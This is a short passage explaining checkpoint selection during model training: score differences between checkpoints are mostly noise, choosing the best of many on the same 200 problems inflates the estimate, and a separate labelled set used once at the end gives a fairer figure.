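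In this example, the person running the training would go back to the checkpoint from step 100 or 200. The three-point difference between them would be mostly noise. If that person picked the best of many checkpoints using the same 200 problems, its score on those problems would overstate how good it is. A second labelled set, used only once at the end, gives a fairer figure.
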